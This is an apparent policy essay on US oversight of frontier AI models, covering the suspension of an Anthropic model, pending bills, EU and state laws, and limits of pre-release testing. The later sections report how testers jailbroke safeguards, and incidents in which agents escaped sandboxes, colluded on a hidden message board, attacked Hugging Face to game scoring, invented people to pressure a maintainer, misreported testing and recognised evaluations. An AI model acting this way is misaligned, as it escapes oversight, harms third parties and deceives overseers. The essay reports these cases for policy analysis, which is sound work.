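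Legion argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also cited the exemption for informational materials. A judge might have had to decide whether remote use is an export, but Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic's models were available again. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

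Anthropic would have benefited most from a ruling, but it also had the most to lose by waiting for one. When reporters asked about Legion's suit, the company referred them to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A week later its models were free of controls. Suing would have antagonised the officials who could lift the restriction soonest, and the company might have lost. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from the usual provisions for judicial review of agency action, so challengers mostly have to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

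Anthropic does sue the government when it cannot reach a deal, as it did over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. That dispute is separate and involves different laws, but its results show why a settlement was attractive. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism. In a related case, a divided appeals panel in Washington then accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. The dispute has lasted many months since the Pentagon applied the label in February, while the talks over Fable 5 took less than three weeks.

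Any developer in this position would face a similar choice. The stronger the government's hold over a valuable model, the more the developer gains from a quick deal, and the less likely a judge is to rule on whether the hold was lawful. A customer such as Legion has less to lose by suing, but its case ends when the government and the developer settle.

Duncan reports that two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what analysis officials had done before acting, what "principled distinctions" the department drew between advanced models, and what guidance other developers could rely on. At the July hearing Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's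 policies instead of funding more enforcement.

### The administration's reply

The administration answers that the June order should be read as written. The White House official who disputed OpenAI's "green light" pointed to the disclaimer in section 3(c). On this view, export controls are a separate, older power that Congress granted for national security, and using them once does not turn a testing programme into a licensing scheme.

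This reading of the order is correct, but it supports the critics' complaint that the disclaimer gives developers no real protection. Kessler further weakened the claim of separation by presenting export controls as the alternative for companies that do not follow the order's pathway.

Officials also deny that the decision was arbitrary. At the hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He added that CAISI, not his bureau, is responsible for this kind of assessment. The government has not published an assessment from before 12 June, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough it was or whether it supported a worldwide ban.

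The better argument is urgency. If officials honestly believed that a jailbreak was about to give foreign intelligence services a powerful hacking tool, they could not wait for Congress to pass a law, or even for a public comment period. Emergency powers exist for such cases, and a mistaken 18-day suspension does less damage than a successful attack on a power grid. The argument is weaker if Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, because suspending one model would then have prevented very little.

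Urgency also cannot justify improvising indefinitely. Kessler seemed to accept this in July. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he described the controls as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government. Asked whether there would be public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that’s going to happen." The administration finished its framework within weeks but kept it private.

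## The case for binding law or prohibition

Many critics of negotiated access want Congress to write the rules that the administration has kept private. They would keep government testing but add published criteria, deadlines, a right of appeal and penalties. Others doubt that testing is enough and want developers to stop some work until they can show it is safe.

### Testing required by statute

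In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They pointed to incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight, and complained that companies had not been fully open about what unreleased models had done.

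*Check Before Launch*, by the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that the United States should vet its most powerful AI models before they reach the public, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. It warns that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. Without more money, a legal duty to test could create a backlog of models awaiting assessment.

A statute could close the most obvious gap in the June order, which is that developers can decline to take part. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to comply with the programme before deploying a covered model, including as open source. Violations would cost at least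 $1 million a day. These penalties are for refusing to take part or deploying without complying, not for failing a test. A law also has to settle what happens when a developer cooperates fully and the results are bad.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The oldest of the three main bills began as a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

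*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the July version of the bill. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks by the time they deployed it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. The department would license private "independent verification organizations" to check the largest developers. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

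The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defined mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if it made a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This leaves a lot to judgement, because two honest reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits were large enough.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. On 2 December Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The entries on judicial review start from the general law on federal agencies.

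| Bill | Who decides | When approval is needed | Power to block | Judicial review | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | A new Commerce Department regulator, relying on independent verifiers | No licensing, and no binding federal safety standards | Yes, for dangerous models | General right to challenge agency decisions, unless the final text limits it | Stronger state laws stay |
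| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A new Commerce Department regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Before release of an advanced model | Yes, including by refusing approval | Same general right | Stronger state laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce secretary, using tests by government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards before internal or external deployment | Yes, with emergency orders available almost immediately | Same general right; sponsors also promise "due process" | Stronger state laws stay |

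The Administrative Procedure Act lets a company challenge an agency's final decision in court unless Congress has ruled that out. Congress largely did so for export controls, so moving the power to block models into an ordinary statute would help developers even if the bill added no appeal provisions. Agency deadlines or a fast route to a judge would still matter more to a developer than the right to sue alone, because a slow case could run past the period when a model would have earned most of its money.

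Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's current approach. That is a fair description of who waits for whom, but the bill would make waiting a legal duty.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Under the bill, evaluators working inside a company could examine a model before the company's own staff used it, a stage the June order leaves to the developer. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

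Most of these measures would start only 18 months after enactment, so if Trump signed the bill in February 2027, they would apply from August 2028. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in seven months of 2026.

In the meantime, the Commerce secretary would have emergency power to halt models. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this as a targeted authority for cases of "serious and immediate danger". Lutnick presumably thought Fable 5 was such a case. Unless the final text requires him to state his evidence and lets someone check it quickly, the first 18 months could look a lot like June 2026, with a firmer legal basis.

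### The Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model the department considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their models.

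The bill's engineering requirement is useful regardless of its other provisions. A company that had prepared for partial shutdowns might have had better options than Anthropic did in June. But the bill deals with a model after something has gone wrong, and officials who had never tested the model would have to decide in a hurry.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. That would conflict with the company's call in June for a statutory power to block unsafe models. A company can sincerely want a fair process and still draft one that rarely blocks anything, which is a good reason for Congress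 not to let a developer write the law.

### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim edits, concluded in a November analysis, "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Without it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

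Republican votes therefore matter, and of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Republican interest in emergency powers is wider. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). An emergency power combined with incident reporting is probably easier to pass than a full approval system.

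State law has been the main obstacle to a deal. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally have left them free to regulate how people use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that paired a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. This pleases the groups that wrote to the Senate, but it removes what the industry most wanted in exchange for accepting federal rules.

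Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, opponents of a statute can argue that it is unnecessary. Supporters can reply that a law requiring audits would add little burden for companies that already undergo them.

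### Laws in Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

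Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give the AI Office the kind of access that CAISI has to negotiate. The office can demand documents. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, through the provider's online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce them.

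The Act is the clearest evidence that governments have options between asking for voluntary cooperation and requiring licenses. Providers can release a model without waiting for approval, but a regulator can still have a legal right to examine and recall it. An investigation that begins after release, however, may come too late for the danger that most worries American officials, a sudden jump in hacking ability.

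California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state documents but no access to models for testing. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, based it on a working group's principle of "trust, but verify", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Large developers must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they applied it to each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the June order does not cover. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

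New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither law gives officials the right to run a developer's model before release.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks of this kind. The details still matter when Congress considers replacing state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act and found that the federal draft counted some incidents that harmed no one. But the draft left out cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. It would have been odd to drop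 that reporting requirement after a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

### Ageing rules and small developers

The most common objection to these laws is that the technology will change faster than they can. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The EU's history supports him. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared.

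The Foundation for American Innovation praised the July FRONTIER Act for avoiding this problem by keeping technical standards out of the statute. The European Commission can likewise change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law. But this flexibility requires a competent agency, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill gave little attention to the body that would do the work. If that agency is weak, officials could end up improvising, as they are now under the June order.

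Approval requirements may also favour the largest companies. Lawyers, auditors and security staff cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and a start-up with a single product suffers more from a two-month wait than Google does. Third Way therefore wants any vetting system to be "pro-competitive".

Most drafts exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. The July FRONTIER Act required independent verification only from "very large" developers, and the earlier federal draft covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a small company with a highly capable model would escape the rules, while a large company with a mediocre one might not. Exemptions based on tested abilities would make more sense, but someone would have to pay to test even the companies that turn out to be exempt.

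### Proposals to stop development

Supporters of prohibition would shift the burden of proof. Work would stay stopped until someone shows that it is safe, whereas under negotiated access a model normally goes ahead unless officials object.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the best-known call for prohibition, its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, who later urged Trump to license frontier models.

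The statement is only a few lines long and does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how to recognise a project heading towards superintelligence before it gets there. Ordinary products could continue, but they are hard to separate from such projects because companies improve their products by the same methods that might lead to superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further in a bill he unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026). An American law would not bind anyone in China, so the more detailed proposals are treaties.

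The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic, accepts ordinary regulation as a start. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls the bill "a great first step" but objects that it does not require developers to disclose anything before they begin training a system or use it internally. A test before public release comes too late if a system is dangerous as soon as it exists.

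MIRI researchers drafted the treaty they would prefer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. The prohibition threshold would be a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. People could keep using existing AI systems that the parties considered safe.

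Verification depends mainly on chips. The parties would track advanced AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into facilities that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40 percent efficiency would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group hiding that many chips could not easily complete a forbidden run. But the same chips could reach 10^22 operations in less than three weeks, so smaller runs would be much easier to hide.

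Chips are a sensible thing to count because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But governments would have to find the chips already sold. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he had been unaware of it. If the seller does not know where its chips went, treaty inspectors would start with a poor record of where they are.

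The agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without this ban, better methods would let developers do more with the same computing power, making the limits too generous over time. The ban would be much harder to verify, because an idea for a better training method can fit in a notebook. Verification would therefore rely on intelligence services, interviews and protected whistleblowers as well as inspections.

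The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. A year of rapid progress has made the second problem worse. Very capable models already exist, some of them open-weight, and a treaty that limits new training would not remove them. Still, the need for verification abroad is a reason to work on verification and does not prove that it is impossible. That need counts most heavily against a purely American ban.

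### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something between conditions and a ban. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". According to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

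This approach uses the prohibitionists' burden of proof but applies it one step at a time. It also needs a measure of ability that rival companies will accept. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the actual next word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

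Perplexity is appealing because it takes little computation and gives a single number that tends to fall smoothly as developers use more data and computing power. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped to establish that pattern in 2020. On 4 December he replied to OpenAI in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts at a task succeed.

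His objections are strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model that way. A developer could also game the measure without much difficulty by making the model's probabilities less confident across the board, which would worsen its perplexity while leaving its preferred answers the same.

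Perplexity also has no natural connection to human ability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even fairly small language models, which could not do most people's jobs. If the limit were set relative to human performance on this test, models would have passed it years ago. The companies would have to choose a lower perplexity and use other evidence to judge how dangerous a model at that level was likely to be.

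The SAFE AI Act would run into a similar problem if CAISI tried to limit the growth of capabilities. The draft also allows limits on inputs, such as computing power, which are easier to count but become less informative as methods improve. A regulator could combine several measures and change them when companies learned to get around one. Companies acting without a regulator would find this harder, partly because agreeing to hold back products risks breaking antitrust law and any company could leave the agreement when it fell behind.

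## Whether testing before release can catch the dangers

The June order, the bills before Congress and OpenAI's proposed limits all depend on someone testing a model before the public can use it. Testers have to find out what the model can do without safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to bypass. How well they can do this depends largely on how much of the model the developer lets them see.

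### What testers get to see

Testers with "black-box" access can send requests to a model and read its replies, but they cannot look inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of current outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what testers gain as a developer gives them more access. The table simplifies that account and adds some of the gaps that remain.

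| What testers get | What it helps them detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Obvious weaknesses in the safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version without refusals or classifiers | What someone who got past the safeguards could do | Abilities that need better prompts or tools to bring out |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a failure reflects a refusal or a real limit; dangerous plans | Anything the model does not write down |
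| Further training and output probabilities ("grey-box") | Hidden abilities; rare answers | Much of what happens inside the model |
| Full access to its internal workings ("white-box") | Internal signs of deception; weaknesses that no ordinary request reveals | Whatever current tools cannot interpret |
| Company documents and staff | Gaps in the company's own tests; weak points in its safeguards | Problems the company has not noticed or disclosed |

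Deeper access to a model, such as seeing its output probabilities, saves testers work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read replies would have to ask about 10,000 times, on average, before seeing it. With access to the probability the model assigns to each successive word, the tester can multiply them to calculate how likely the answer is, without waiting for it to appear.

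Deeper access also creates risks and extra work. A tester's notes on how to defeat a classifier would be useful to an attacker who stole them, and the developer has to assign staff to supervise the testing. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems, for example by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers examine it through a controlled interface. CAISI often gets versions with reduced safeguards, which gives it much deeper access than a tester who sees only the finished product has. It is unclear whether CAISI or the NSA can also examine a model's internals.

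The time testers have matters as much as their access. Outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most models. The June order allows at most 30 days, or about 21 business days, which is close to the EU minimum.

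### How Fable 5's safeguards did

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, includes findings written by UK AISI. The institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 for hacking ability and found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In a similar exercise with basic defences added, it got as far as step 21 of 23 but did not finish.

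UK AISI warned that such results can overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. Its simulated networks have no staff defending them, so they are easier to attack than a real company's. But a larger computing allowance would probably have improved the model's scores.

The institute also attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to longer tasks, in which the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a whole long task, but they were still working on that when Anthropic released it. UK AISI described the results as interim and said they came from "a compressed testing window".

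Other testers had less success. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that outside bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One partner made harmful single requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The announcement acknowledges that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Expert attackers can get further than a fixed list of public techniques because they change their approach after each failure.

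Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in launch week, and Anthropic withdrew the model three days after releasing it. The published record suggests that this was not a failure of testing. UK AISI had already found a jailbreak that, from the short descriptions available, seems at least as serious as Amazon's. Anthropic had disclosed it publicly by launch day and judged the model safe enough to release. The dispute that followed was about how much weakness in the safeguards was acceptable.

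Anthropic said that its repair, a new classifier, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless work. It wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's verdict is public only through Anthropic, which did not specify when CAISI first tested the old safeguards. The verdict also seems to conflict with the US official's account that CAISI and the NSA had found the company's first changes inadequate. Both accounts could be true if CAISI meant that the safeguards were strong compared with those of other models.

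Blocking 99 percent of attempts is also weaker than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that the few replies that got through did not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic can also watch for repeated attempts and cut off the account. The bigger limitation is that the figure covers one known technique and gives little idea of how the classifier would handle new ones.

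Testing has improved safeguards before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both agencies access at several stages of development. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that their findings led the company to change its defences. The system card for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though Anthropic is again reporting on its own product.

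### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from the kinds that users will send later, and the safeguards block every one. Statistically, that result is not enough to conclude that the safeguards almost never fail.

Let p be the true chance that the safeguards fail on one of these requests. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 of them is (1 − p)^1000. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent. For a large number of trials n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

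A model that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would fail 30,000 times in 10 million similar requests. The true rate may be much lower, but to bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Attackers make this problem worse because they do not choose requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a classifier. A tester who samples 1,000 phrasings has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one that works. An attacker who finds one, perhaps by using another AI model to try variations, can reuse it and post it online for others. The classifier would then fail on nearly all of that attacker's requests, even though its failure rate on random requests would still be one in a million.

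For this reason, testers often measure how much skilled effort it takes to break safeguards. UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but finding universal jailbreaks took longer as safeguards improved, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. However, UK AISI asked readers not to compare its hours on Fable 5 with its results for other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks during testing. Anthropic's public bug bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, but they targeted Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and Fable itself was open only to a private group.

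Tests of ability can also miss abilities that a model has. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or a badly worded task.

### Harm before release

Testing a model just before launch makes most sense if the danger begins at launch. But in July 2026, AI agents did harm inside a developer's own testing programme, and agents in a government's tests came close to doing more harm.

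OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the models was a research model the company had never intended to release. The models ran as agents with reduced safeguards, in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. They found ways around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

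The independent evaluator METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to trick the scoring system into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

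Warning signs had appeared well before July. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these signs were. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July that led the company to its agents' activity, and the next day it connected that activity to the break-in.

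A test of OpenAI's public products might have missed the danger. After the incident, the company found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold compared with the research setup. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had been running such monitors on these evaluations. The company already knew what to look for when it made both findings.

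GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which is harder for supporters of testing to explain. CAISI had been testing GPT-5.6 before its general release on 9 July, and within days copies of it were helping to attack another company. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated in a summary of the findings that it accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. CAISI may have had no opportunity to see this behaviour, since it appeared among large numbers of agents that had found a way to communicate. But testers will not learn how large groups of agents behave by examining one at a time.

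UK AISI then found a similar problem in its own tests. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

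Both models were already in use by then, at least among selected customers, and the testing conditions helped to create the danger. UK AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. Those choices also removed protections that limit what an agent can do. The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

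Nolan relays a report of a similar incident, in which a Meta model got into another company's systems after a contractor misconfigured a test, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major developers. After the UK incident, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. It also declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited by Ticong. It is unclear whether the incident was the reason, but the refusal meant that experienced testers missed the period when their findings could most easily have changed the product.

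### Internal deployment and the 30-day window

The June order's access period would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company had no plan to release it to anyone. The same would be true of any model that a company kept for its own work, however capable it was.

Even when a model does go on sale, officials may get access to it late. If employees start using a new model in June and the company releases it to partners on 1 October, officials need not see it until 1 September. By then it may have spent three months writing the company's software and running experiments. The reported preference for versions close to launch makes this worse, because it steers officials away from the earlier versions that employees are already using.

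Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively before release and published some of what went wrong. In one case, the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. In another, it reported that it had tested some work end to end when it had not. These incidents are minor, but officials would want this kind of evidence about a model with access to a company's systems, and a hacking benchmark is unlikely to produce it.

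Officials could still use the 30 days to ask for records of incidents during internal use, check who has access to the model and how the company monitors it, and recommend changes before the company trains the model's successor. These steps depend on the developer's cooperation and can't undo harm that has already happened.

Earlier testing is feasible. UK AISI had early versions of Mythos 5 and has developed tests for models used inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. A government could run a test like this before a company gives a model wide internal access, which is close to what the SAFE AI Act proposes.

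Companies currently write their own rules for using their models internally. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These rules are sensible and would probably have limited the July attack, but the June order gives officials no right to check that OpenAI follows them.

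### Models that recognise a test

Testing before release is less informative if an AI model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and this may be a problem with current models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognised evaluations and reasoned about how it would be graded at significant rates, and that it did not always put this in writing. A tester who reads only the model's replies and written reasoning would therefore miss some of it.

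Models can also work out a lot about where they are. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide identifying details. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history.

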